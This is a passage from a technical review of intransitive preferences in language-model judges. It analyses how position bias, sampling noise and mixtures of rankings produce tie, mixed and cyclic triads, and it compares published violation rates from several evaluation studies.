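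### How position bias produces a semiorder

Position bias can create individual ties and, under simple assumptions, give the whole set of recorded preferences the structure of a semiorder. This is a derivation, not a published finding, but its starting point is standard. Statistical models of paired comparison have included order effects since at least 1977 (*DIAL*, 2026), and Buchanan and Foster treat position bias as a constant added to the first option's logit.

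Suppose a model has a utility u for each option and adds a constant β, greater than zero, to the option listed first. It picks the option with the higher total and, if the totals are equal, the first one. It then chooses x over y as follows:

- With x first, it picks x if u(x) + β ≥ u(y).
- With y first, it picks x if u(x) > u(y) + β.

The researcher records x ≻ y only if the model picks x both times. The second condition guarantees the first, because an option that wins without the bonus also wins with it. Therefore

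x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + β.

This is Luce's semiorder with a threshold of δ = β. If the two utilities are no more than β apart, the model picks whichever option comes first, and the researcher records a tie. A bias towards the second position gives the same result, with the size of the bias as the threshold.

The model itself has no threshold in this derivation. Its utilities rank every option, and even a tiny difference between the totals determines its choice. The three essays show how much the result depends on the method.

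| Method | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, with the lower-scoring essay first | Y ≻ X | Z ≻ Y | X ≻ Z | Cyclic triad |
| Both orders | X ~ Y | Y ~ Z | X ≻ Z | Tie triad |
| Corrected logits | X ≻ Y | Y ≻ Z | X ≻ Z | Transitive |

In the first row, position acts like experience in Tversky's employer example. It decides the two close comparisons in favor of the worse essay, but the gap between X and Z is too large for it to overcome. The resulting cycle could matter if a trader controls the order of the options. Asking in both orders removes the cycle and leaves a tie triad. *TrustJudge* (2025), which codes verdicts as 1, 0 (a tie) or −1, would count that triad as an inconsistency, even though the model's scores rank the essays correctly.

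The size of the bias determines how many ties appear. Without bias, X, Y and Z would have a strict ranking. With a bonus of 2 or more, all three would tie, as they would for a model that always picks the first option. The tie triad appears only if the bonus is at least 1 and less than 2.

If the bias is constant, as the derivation assumes, every verdict that changes when the order is swapped should favour the same position. *BayesJudge* (2026) provides a check, using three models that compared text summaries. The changed verdicts favoured the second position in 794 of 795 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 68 of 106 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The assumption looks reasonable for the first model, rougher for the second and poor for the third. A constant bias should also change verdicts mostly on close pairs, and earlier research that Brocai and Becker review found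 that position bias is concentrated there.

If the bonus instead depends on which option comes first, x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + β(y), so ≻ is an interval order. If the bonus depends on both options, mixed triads become possible. As long as the bonus is never negative, cycles remain impossible in either case, because an option can win in both orders only if it has the higher utility.

The other main assumption is that there is no sampling noise. At a temperature of 1.0, with one answer in each order, the example model would tie X and Y only about 60% of the time, favouring X in both orders 35% of the time and Y in both orders 5% of the time. Random verdicts like these can produce cycles even if the bias is constant. Always taking the model's most likely answer avoids this problem. The derivation also requires an option's utility to stay the same across comparisons, which is not guaranteed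 because a model processes each pair separately.

### Equal worth, poor discrimination or habit

A measured tie may therefore occur because the model rates the options as equally good, fails to tell them apart, or favors whichever option is in a certain position. The corrected logit gap helps to identify position bias. For X and Y the gap is 1, so the model distinguishes between them and its verdict changes because of their position. If the gap is close to zero, the researcher needs outside evidence to tell whether the options are equally good or the model has missed a difference.

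Even an explicit "Tie" can be a failure to discriminate. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked models to compare pairs of answers and allowed them to call a tie. Some pairs differed only in how they displayed citations, so a tie was correct. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of these pairs. As the instructions to ignore citations became stricter, the models stopped rewarding citations, but they also began to call some of the 91 clear cases ties. The instructions had made the models less sensitive to moderate differences in quality, although they still told right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy.

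Genuine indifference may not show up as a tie. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked models to choose on behalf of imaginary users. For example, a user might have no preference between bright and muted phone cases, and the researchers would change only the user's attitude to risk, which should not affect the choice. In tests on five open models, changing an unrelated trait noticeably shifted such choices in 37.7% to 76.3% of the simulated situations. The models often reported correctly that the user had no preference and still let the other trait influence the choice. The preferences belonged to invented users, not to the models, but the results show that a forced choice can look like a preference even when a model has correctly identified indifference.

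## How often language models' choices are intransitive, and in which way

When researchers record ties in a language model's answers, most intransitive triads are tie triads, and cycles are rare or absent. When the model must pick a winner for every pair, there are no ties, so every intransitive triad is a cycle. Published violation rates range from zero to more than 60%, but much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a violation and how close the options are in quality.

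### Most intransitive triads contain ties

Brocai and Becker report the three types of triad separately. Besides the 200 student essays, they used 200 excerpts from school texts and asked which of two excerpts students would find easier to understand. Their six judges were a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies. As with the essays, a verdict that changed with the order of the two texts counted as a tie. No judge produced a cyclic triad on either set of texts (0.0%). Each cell in the table below gives the figure for the school texts, then the figure for the essays.

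| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Mixed triads | Tie triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22% / 21% | 0.8% / 4.9% | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% / 27% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 9.5% / 13.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% / 22% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 6.2% / 7.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16% / 17% | 0.8% / 0.0% | 4.1% / 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% / 66% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.2% / 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% / 16% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 7.8% / 4.9% |

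Across all judges, about 94% of the intransitive triads were tie triads and the rest were mixed. The reported cycle rate was 0.0%. The published percentages fit counts out of 243 triads for the school texts and 225 for the essays, and in samples of that size a judge with a true cycle rate of about 1% could still show no cycles.

Judges that changed their verdicts more often also had more intransitive triads, with a correlation of 0.928 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity largely reflects the same indecision that shows up as position bias. They also argue that a tie triad can be a valid set of judgments, because the gap between A and C may be large enough to judge even when the other two pairs are too close to call, which is the same threshold effect as in Luce's coffee example.

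Their data fit this account. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on 34% of the pairs in the quarter that teachers had rated closest together, but on only 4% of those in the quarter they had rated furthest apart.

The scarcity of mixed triads is further evidence of a threshold. As a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-5.4 mini ranked the school texts perfectly, except that a random 20% of pairs came out as ties. Tie triads would then make up 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of all triads, close to the observed 9.5%. But 0.2 × 0.8² = 12.8% of triads would be mixed, with the best and worst texts tied and the third still ranked between them, and the observed figure is 0.4%. Ties therefore rarely fall across the widest gap in a triad, as a threshold requires.

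The few mixed triads still matter because a semiorder cannot contain any. Some may be due to chance, since the two OpenAI models' output cannot be made fully repeatable. But both Ministral models and Gemma 3 12B also produced a few, even though Brocai and Becker ran them without random sampling. GPT-5.4 nano had the most, at 4.9% on the essays. Its changed verdicts were also the least one-sided of the six models', so a constant position bias describes it poorly.

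A high rate of tie triads does not make a judge's overall ranking much worse. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B had almost three times as many tie triads as GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' rankings (0.68 and 0.69).

Brocai and Becker also cite *TrustJudge* for the claim that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* itself says only that ties cause "most" inconsistencies, and shows the split between two classes of violation in a chart. The 85–90% figure is plausible, given the 94% in Brocai and Becker's own data. If it covers only tie triads, it understates how often ties are involved, because *TrustJudge* groups mixed triads, which contain one tie each, with cycles.

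### Rates for sets of four or five

The best-known result in *TrustJudge* is that a new way of combining verdicts cut Llama 3.1 70B's violation rate from 15.22% to 4.40%. Each rate is the share of sets of five answers to the same question that contained at least one intransitive triad, rather than the share of triads that were intransitive. The researchers also applied this measure to sets of four. They used these larger sets because they thought sets of three gave too few cases to tell models apart.

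| Judge | Sets of four, before and after | Sets of five, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

A set of five contains ten triads and a set of four contains only four, so the same judge is more likely to show a violation in the larger set. If 7.2% of sets of four contain a violation, and each of those sets has between one and four intransitive triads, then between 1.8% and 7.2% of all triads are intransitive.

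These rates include all three types, grouped into two classes. "Inequality" violations are tie triads. "Circular" violations are triads where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. These can be cycles, where the judge prefers C to A, or mixed triads, where it ties them, so the size of this class does not show how many cycles there were.

An appendix to *TrustJudge* reports how often triads were intransitive when judges compared answers to 120 questions separately for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Before the new method was applied, the rate was 18.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 17.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 19.6% for Gemma 2 27B. In the same test, 44.7% of Llama 3.1 70B's sets of four contained a violation, compared with 7.2% in the main experiment. The two experiments used different questions and instructions, so a violation rate depends on the test as well as the model.

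The new method works mainly by turning ties into preferences. The ordinary procedure records a tie when the judge declares one or when its verdicts in the two orders conflict. The new method instead adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and picks the largest total. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for answer X, 30% for Y and 10% for a tie when X comes first, and 40% for X, 50% for Y and 10% for a tie when Y comes first. The most likely verdict changes from X to Y, so the ordinary procedure records a tie. The totals are 100 for X, 80 for Y and 20 for a tie, so the new method records a preference for X. The drop from 15.22% to 4.40% therefore does not mean the judge became better at telling answers apart.

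*TrustJudge* also includes an optional tolerance, δ, and counts two answers as tied if the gap between them is no larger than δ. The default is zero, but the researchers recommend a small positive value. When the gap is a difference between two scores, this rule is Luce's definition of a semiorder. With a tolerance of 0.3, for example, scores of 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 form a tie triad, which is a violation under the paper's own definition.

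### Distance from a ranking with ties

A researcher can count how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, rather than counting faulty triads. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* does this for 13 models and 650 questions. The ranking must be a *weak order*, which allows ties but requires them to be transitive. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, and each model judged every pair in both orders.

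The researchers used two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both. On average, it needed changes to 1.09 of its 30 verdicts per question on the easy set and 4.08 on the hard set. Llama 3.1 8B did worst on the hard set, with 8.87.

These scores mostly measure position bias. If a model picks the first answer in both orders, any ranking contradicts at least one of its two verdicts. Each changed verdict therefore adds at least one to the score. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, which accounts for 92% of its score. For the other models on that set, the share ranges from 89% to 98%.

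If a judge's only fault were a constant position bias, its score would equal its number of changed verdicts, because a ranking of the answers by the judge's own utilities would disagree with exactly one of the two verdicts on each affected pair. Tie triads that come from position bias therefore add nothing to the score beyond the changed verdicts.

The remainder after subtracting the changed verdicts is more informative because it reflects contradictions that no ranking can avoid, such as a cycle in which every preference holds in both orders. On the hard set, the remainder ranges from about 0.16 changes per question for GPT-5-Chat to 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Even the larger figure is less than one verdict in 30. A tie triad can contribute to the remainder if the judge explicitly declares both ties in both orders.

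The researchers also tested 20 graduate students on 50 questions. The students scored 6.52 on the hard set, worse than six of the 13 models and better than the other seven. Changed verdicts account for 4.98 of that score, and the remaining 1.54 is larger than any model's remainder. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the score includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person.

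### Cycles when every pair has a winner

If a model chose at random and every pair had a winner, a quarter of triads would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triads from their models' preferences over 500 states of the world and estimated the probability of a cycle. That probability fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest.

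This result also limits how common tie triads could be, if the researchers drew each pair's winner according to how often the model chose it. Each option in a tied pair would then win half the time, and one of the four combinations of winners in a tie triad's two tied pairs is a cycle. With a cycle rate below 1%, at most about 4% of triads could be tie triads. That is near the bottom of the range that Brocai and Becker found, perhaps because the options were further apart. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, whereas the essays all answered the same assignment.

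Cycles are more common when models judge long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates cover only testable triads. If B beats both A and C, the test leaves the triad out, because no result between A and C could complete a cycle. Every cycle is testable, but only a third of transitive triads are if the answers come in random order. After correcting for this, roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads are cycles.

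Even the corrected rates are higher than Brocai and Becker's 0.0%. The studies used different models and texts, and they also treated close calls differently. A test that shows each pair in both orders can record a close call as a tie, while a forced choice turns it into a win. A cycle may also arise when a model's answers mix several transitive rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes.

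Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models decide which of two homeless households should get help first, and which of two emergency patients. They measured cycles with the *coefficient of consistency*, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced for human judges:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Here T is the number of cyclic triads and T_max is the largest number possible. With many options, T_max is about a quarter of all triads, so ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the share of triads that are cyclic. A score of 0.8 means about 5% of triads are cyclic.

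A judge can get a high score without having stable preferences. If it invented a new random ranking for each run, it would never produce a cycle within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared rankings from separate runs. Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs.

Buchanan and Foster come closest to testing the kind of choice a trader could exploit, since their options were investment portfolios with different returns and risks. For each triad of portfolios, they had the model compare a with b, b with c, and a with c, and they corrected for position bias. They scored a triad only if the first two comparisons formed a strict chain, such as a ≻ b and b ≻ c. The model passed if it also preferred a to c, which would happen half the time if it chose at random.

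Eleven of the 12 models passed at least 95.7% of these tests, and four of them passed every one. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7%. The researchers' summary gives 95.7% as the bottom of the range, although their table includes this lower figure. Rephrasing the main prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's pass rate from 95.7% to 94.0% with one version and 90.1% with another.

This test can never detect a tie triad. Two of the three pairs in a tie triad are ties, so at least one of the first two comparisons is a tie, and the test excludes the triad. A mixed triad can fail the test if the tie is between a and c. In practice this could happen only with the models whose choices the researchers sampled, because a corrected logit gap is almost never exactly zero. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence against frequent cycles, but they don't show whether the models' indifference is transitive.

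### What each measure can detect

Buchanan and Foster tested only models available by June 2026, so their results do not cover systems released later that year. Larger models had fewer violations in several of these experiments, but the trend is not reliable enough to predict rates for newer models. In *TrustJudge*, Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than the 27B version. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, had violations in 44.6% of sets of four, compared with 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

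None of these measures tests for the two-and-two and three-and-one patterns, so none can establish that a model's preferences form a semiorder. *TrustJudge* examines sets of four, but only for faulty triads within them. The verdicts in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* would be enough to check for both patterns, since they cover every pair of six answers per question in both orders.

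| Source | What it measures | Cyclic triads | Mixed triads | Tie triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brocai and Becker | Share of triads of each type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *TrustJudge* | Share of sets with at least one faulty triad | Yes, but grouped with mixed triads | Yes, but grouped with cycles | Yes |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Changes needed to reach a weak order | Yes, but not as a separate count | Hidden if the tie comes from position bias | Hidden if the ties come from position bias |
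| Mazeika and colleagues | Probability of a cycle | Yes | Only indirectly, when the tie turns into a cycle | Only indirectly, when ties turn into cycles |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Share of testable triads that are cycles | Yes | Only indirectly, when the tie turns into a cycle | Only indirectly, when ties turn into cycles |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Number of cycles relative to the maximum | Yes | Only indirectly, when the tie turns into a cycle | Only indirectly, when ties turn into cycles |
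| Buchanan and Foster | Share of strict chains that the third comparison confirms | Yes | Only if the third comparison is an exact tie | No |

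## Threshold, noise or several rankings: what produces the intransitivity

A tie triad in a language model's answers has at least three explanations. The model may rank the options on one utility scale but treat them as tied when their utilities differ only slightly, as in Luce's semiorder. It may rank them on one scale but answer with some randomness, so that close comparisons vary from one trial to the next. Or it may switch between several consistent rankings. These explanations predict different proportions of tie, mixed and cyclic triads, and none of them fits all the published data.

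### One scale with random noise

In a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, each comparison adds a new random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, to each option's utility, and the option with the higher total is chosen. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a slightly different distribution, which makes the probability of choosing the better option 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) when the utilities differ by g. In both models, choices are nearly even when the utilities are close and nearly certain when they are far apart.

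Language models have noise of this kind built in. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling one token at temperature 1.0 is equivalent to adding independent random amounts to the logits and picking the highest total, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula for a choice between two answers. This result applies within a single question. When each pair is compared in a separate question, the logit gap between A and C need not equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

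Suppose the gaps do add up, and A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in logits. A researcher asks about each pair twice and records a tie if the answers disagree. The model has no position bias, and the two answers are independent.

| Pair | Better option wins both times | Answers disagree (tie) | Worse option wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731² = 0.534 | 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.393 | 0.269² = 0.072 |
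| B and C | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |
| A and C | 0.881² = 0.776 | 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.210 | 0.119² = 0.014 |

The three pairs combine as follows:

- A tie triad needs exactly two ties. A ties with B and B with C, but not A with C, with probability 0.393² × 0.790 = 0.122. A ties with C and exactly one of the other pairs ties with probability 2 × 0.210 × 0.393 × 0.607 = 0.100. The total is 22.2%.
- A mixed triad needs one tie and a chain of strict preferences from one tied option, through the third, to the other. If A and C tie, the probability is 0.210 × (0.534² + 0.072²) = 0.061. If A and B tie, it is 0.393 × (0.776 × 0.072 + 0.534 × 0.014) = 0.025, and it is the same if B and C tie. The total is 11.1%.
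- A cyclic triad needs three strict preferences that form a loop, with probability 0.534² × 0.014 + 0.072² × 0.776 = 0.8%.

An agent with perfectly transitive utilities would therefore show an intransitive triad about a third of the time.

Mixed triads are half as common as tie triads in this example, and the Bradley–Terry formula implies the same ratio for any three utilities. If the utilities of two options differ by d, the pair's three possible results have probabilities in the ratio eᵈ : 2 : e⁻ᵈ. A tie triad in which this is the only untied pair has weight 2 × 2 × (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ). A mixed triad in which this is the only tied pair has weight 2 × (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ), because the gaps along the chain between the two options add up to d. The second weight is half the first for every pair.

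### Too few mixed triads for noise alone

The measured ratio is mostly far below one half. The percentages that Brocai and Becker report correspond to about 313 tie triads and 20 mixed triads, a ratio of 0.06. Eleven of the 20 mixed triads came from GPT-5.4 nano judging the essays, where the ratio was 0.46. Across the other eleven combinations of judge and texts, the ratio was 0.03. Four of the six judges always gave their most likely answer, so sampling noise cannot explain their ties.

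Position bias lowers the ratio expected from noise. If the model adds a bonus of β logits to the option listed first, the ratio falls from one half to 1/(eᵝ + e⁻ᵝ). We can infer β from the share q of changed verdicts that favour the first position, which gives a predicted ratio of √(q(1 − q)). For GPT-5.4 mini on the school texts, q was 0.97, so the predicted ratio is 0.17, compared with a measured ratio of 0.04.

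Noise combined with position bias predicts about 48 mixed triads in total, compared with the 20 observed. These totals exclude Gemma 3 4B, whose changed verdicts almost all favoured the first position. The prediction is close for GPT-5.4 nano on the essays (10 predicted, 11 observed) but much too high for the same judge on the school texts (12 predicted, 2 observed).

A threshold predicts no mixed triads, but only if the model settles close calls by position or declares them ties. If it instead tossed a fair coin whenever two utilities were within the threshold, its two answers about a tied pair would agree half the time, and the researcher would record a strict preference in those cases. A true tie triad would then be recorded as a tie triad a quarter of the time and as a mixed triad another quarter. The scarcity of mixed triads therefore points to a threshold with close calls settled by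 position, as in the derivation from a constant position bias.

This may also be why GPT-5.4 nano, the judge with the weakest directional bias, had the most mixed triads. But its bias was weaker on the school texts (61% of changed verdicts favoured the first position) than on the essays (21%), yet it produced far fewer mixed triads on the school texts. Twelve data points from six judges are too few to decide whether the explanation is right.

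A hybrid of threshold and noise fits the pattern better than either alone. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) describes a semiorder with two thresholds, one for the smallest difference an agent sometimes notices and one for the smallest it notices reliably. When a difference falls between the two thresholds, the agent may or may not have a preference. It can therefore notice that A is better than B and that B is better than C, yet miss the difference between A and C. This allows mixed triads but no cycles, which is what Brocai and Becker found.

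### Several consistent rankings

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can be cyclic even if each voter has a consistent ranking. If a third of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A language model that picked one of these rankings at random for each answer would likewise choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time.

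With two independent answers per pair, the cyclic direction wins both times with probability 4/9, the answers disagree with probability 4/9, and the other direction wins both times with probability 1/9. A threshold or noise would produce quite different probabilities.

| Explanation | Example | Tie triads | Mixed triads | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with position settling close calls | Utilities of 1.5δ, 0.75δ and 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
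| Bradley–Terry noise | Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 logits | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Several rankings | Condorcet's three, equally often | 32.9% | 28.0% | 8.9% |

Bradley–Terry noise can never push the cyclic share above 3.1%, which it reaches when all three options have the same utility.

Several rankings can also produce the same pattern as a threshold. Suppose a model ranks the options B, A, C half the time and A, C, B the other half. It always prefers A to C, but chooses B over each of them half the time. With enough answers to each question, these frequencies look exactly like a tie triad, although B is always ranked first or last, never between A and C.

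### A test of the single-ranking assumption

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue for this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and the people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two pedestrians. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and always chose one item.

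The test relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) sets out three probabilistic versions of transitivity. Let p(i, j) be the probability of choosing i over j, and suppose that p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least one half.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(i, j) and p(j, k).
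- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because if A ranks above B and B above C, the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. An agent can violate this condition without having cyclic preferences. If a language model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the condition requires it to choose A over C at least 90% of the time. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would violate the condition, but would not create a cycle because the model still chooses A more often than C.

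Chawla and colleagues ordered the items in each task by Borda count, which is an item's average share of wins against the others. For every three items in that order, they calculated how far the probability for the outer pair fell short of the strong condition, then averaged the shortfalls. Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve relating the probability of a win to the difference in Borda count, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and calculated the shortfall in each. The curve could take any shape that never fell as the difference grew. They adapted this approach from Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024).

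The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. In one example from the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Neither a threshold on one scale nor independent noise can produce a cycle of choice probabilities like this one.

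They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it picks one ranking at random, and then either tosses a coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The effective number of rankings, which counts a rarely used ranking as less than one, varied from 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine. On the city task, two of DeepSeek's fitted rankings placed Denver third by population and its main ranking placed it 41st, when it was actually 19th. The researchers also withheld a fifth of the pairs, and the model with several rankings usually predicted the answers to them at least as well as a single ranking did.

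### Why the result also counts against a simple semiorder

Strong stochastic transitivity seems to conflict with Luce's semiorder. Suppose an agent settles every tie with a fair coin. In a tie triad with A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, it chooses B over A half the time and A over C every time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose B over C every time, but it does so only half the time, so every tie triad violates the condition.

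The test avoids this problem because it checks the options only in Borda order. A wins three quarters of its comparisons, B half and C a quarter, so the order is A, B, C. A beats C with probability 1, well above the one half for A against B and for B against C, so there is no shortfall. The fitted curve can also be a step, staying at one half for small differences and jumping to 1 for large ones. A semiorder that settles ties with a fair coin should therefore pass, and so should one that settles them by position, because each item comes first equally often. The models failed, which counts against both.

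The evidence against a threshold is somewhat weaker than the evidence against Bradley–Terry noise. The test uses Borda counts in place of utilities. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works best when probabilities change smoothly with utility, whereas a threshold makes them change abruptly.

An agent with a single ranking can also fail the test if its thresholds vary between options. In the example of three sure sums and a gamble, the agent always prefers $102 to $101 and $101 to $100, but chooses between the gamble and any of the sums with equal probability. The gamble and $101 then have the same Borda count. If $101 is ranked above the gamble, the agent chooses $102 over $101 every time but $102 over the gamble only half the time, a shortfall of one half. If the gamble is ranked above $101, there is an equal shortfall between the gamble and $100. Moral dilemmas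 seem likely to contain comparisons of this kind, because they set one person's age against another's profession. The cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman still needs another explanation, because an agent with one utility scale and varying thresholds has no cycles.

### What the mixture leaves unexplained

Several rankings do not account for all of the shortfall. In the eight combinations where the fitted model needed only one ranking, the average shortfall was still 1 to 8 percentage points larger than in the simulations. The highest estimates of the number of rankings, those above 4.8, are the least certain. They are close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed, and checks on simulated data show that the method becomes less accurate with five rankings. The researchers also note that the method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated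 across comparisons.

Position bias may explain part of the remaining shortfall. To rule out effects of the prompt, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with the wording and item order fixed, and the result was significant in every condition. But fixing the order leaves position bias in the data. The isotopes, for example, are numbered from the longest half-life to the shortest, so one condition always lists the shorter-lived isotope first. A constant bias towards the first position could then produce cycles, as it did with the three essays when the lower-scoring one always came first.

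The main analysis avoids this problem by combining both orders, but it also combines four versions of the prompt, and a model might rank the items differently under each. A stronger check would fix the wording and average over the two orders, which none of the published controls do.

### Why the experiments disagree

Chawla and colleagues' findings are compatible with the absence of cycles in Brocai and Becker's data. A model that chooses A over C 60% of the time when strong stochastic transitivity requires 90% violates that condition, but it still usually chooses A. Brocai and Becker asked about each pair only once in each order, so they could not distinguish 60% from 90%. Their judges also applied one standard to similar texts, whereas a Moral Machine dilemma involves age, sex, profession and whether a pedestrian is crossing legally.

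The choice of models may matter too. Three of Chawla and colleagues' models, including GPT-OSS 20B, write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can differ each time, so it is natural to describe them as switching between rankings. For a model that answers immediately, "several rankings" may only describe the probabilities of its answers. Chawla and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

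An experiment on films found fewer preference cycles than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triads were cycles, depending on the language model, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths.

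The models answered at a temperature of 0, and when Jee and Shaw repeated a question, the answer matched the majority answer at least 95.9% of the time on average. The Bradley–Terry simulations therefore assumed much more randomness than the models showed, and random answers can explain few of the remaining cycles. Some may come from position bias, since each comparison listed the films in a random order, and others from consistent quirks in how a model judges particular pairs.

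Gambles provide evidence for a different kind of threshold. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open-weight models Tversky's gambles and similar sets. They read the choice probabilities directly from each model and averaged them over both orders of the options, so neither sampling noise nor a constant position bias could create cycles. They still found 330 cycles among 6,000 triads.

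Of these cycles, 222 ran in the direction that a lexicographic semiorder predicts, and 108 ran the other way. In the predicted direction, the model chooses the larger prize when the chances of winning are close and the better chance when they are far apart. Fourteen models had more cycles in this direction, five had more in the other, and one had no cycles. Qwen 3 30B alone accounted for 54 of the 222. This suggests that some models apply a threshold to one attribute, although the count includes cycles in which the choice probabilities were very close to one half.

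### Which tests would separate the explanations

Song and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain each model's choices. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If a model only ever switches between rankings, its probabilities around the cycle can therefore add up to no more than 2:

p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can explain the data exactly when every triad meets this condition in both directions. Neither this condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. Condorcet's example, with three probabilities of 2/3, meets the condition but violates weak stochastic transitivity, while probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.4 do the reverse. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on another team's study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe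 the two conditions as different ways to model variable choices and use both to reclassify that study's participants.

On average, the models met the mixture condition in 25 to 28 of 30 combinations of gambles and question formats, depending on the temperature. This is weak evidence that models switch between several rankings, because a model that chooses almost evenly between all the options also meets the condition. Gemma 3 27B met it in only about 5 or 6 of the 30, so switching between rankings can't explain most of its results.

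Patterns of four options would be more informative, because a mixture of rankings can easily produce both patterns that a semiorder forbids. Suppose a model ranks the options w, x, y, z half the time and y, z, w, x the other half. It always prefers w to x and y to z but is evenly split on every other pair, which is the two-and-two pattern. If the model instead always ranks w, x and y in that order, but puts z first half the time and last the other half, it produces the three-and-one pattern.

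Bradley–Terry noise produces neither pattern once there are enough answers per pair. If splits between 47.5% and 52.5% count as ties, two options tie exactly when their utilities differ by no more than about 0.1 logits, and the recorded preferences form a semiorder. With only two answers per pair, though, the patterns could appear by chance.

To separate noise from a threshold, researchers would have to look at how choice frequencies change with the difference in utility.

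| Result, with many answers per pair and both orders averaged | One threshold | Bradley–Terry noise | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency as the difference in utility grows | Stays at one half, then jumps to 1 | Rises smoothly from one half | Need not follow any single scale |
| Majority preferences form a cycle | No | No | Possible |
| Two-and-two or three-and-one patterns | No | No | Possible |

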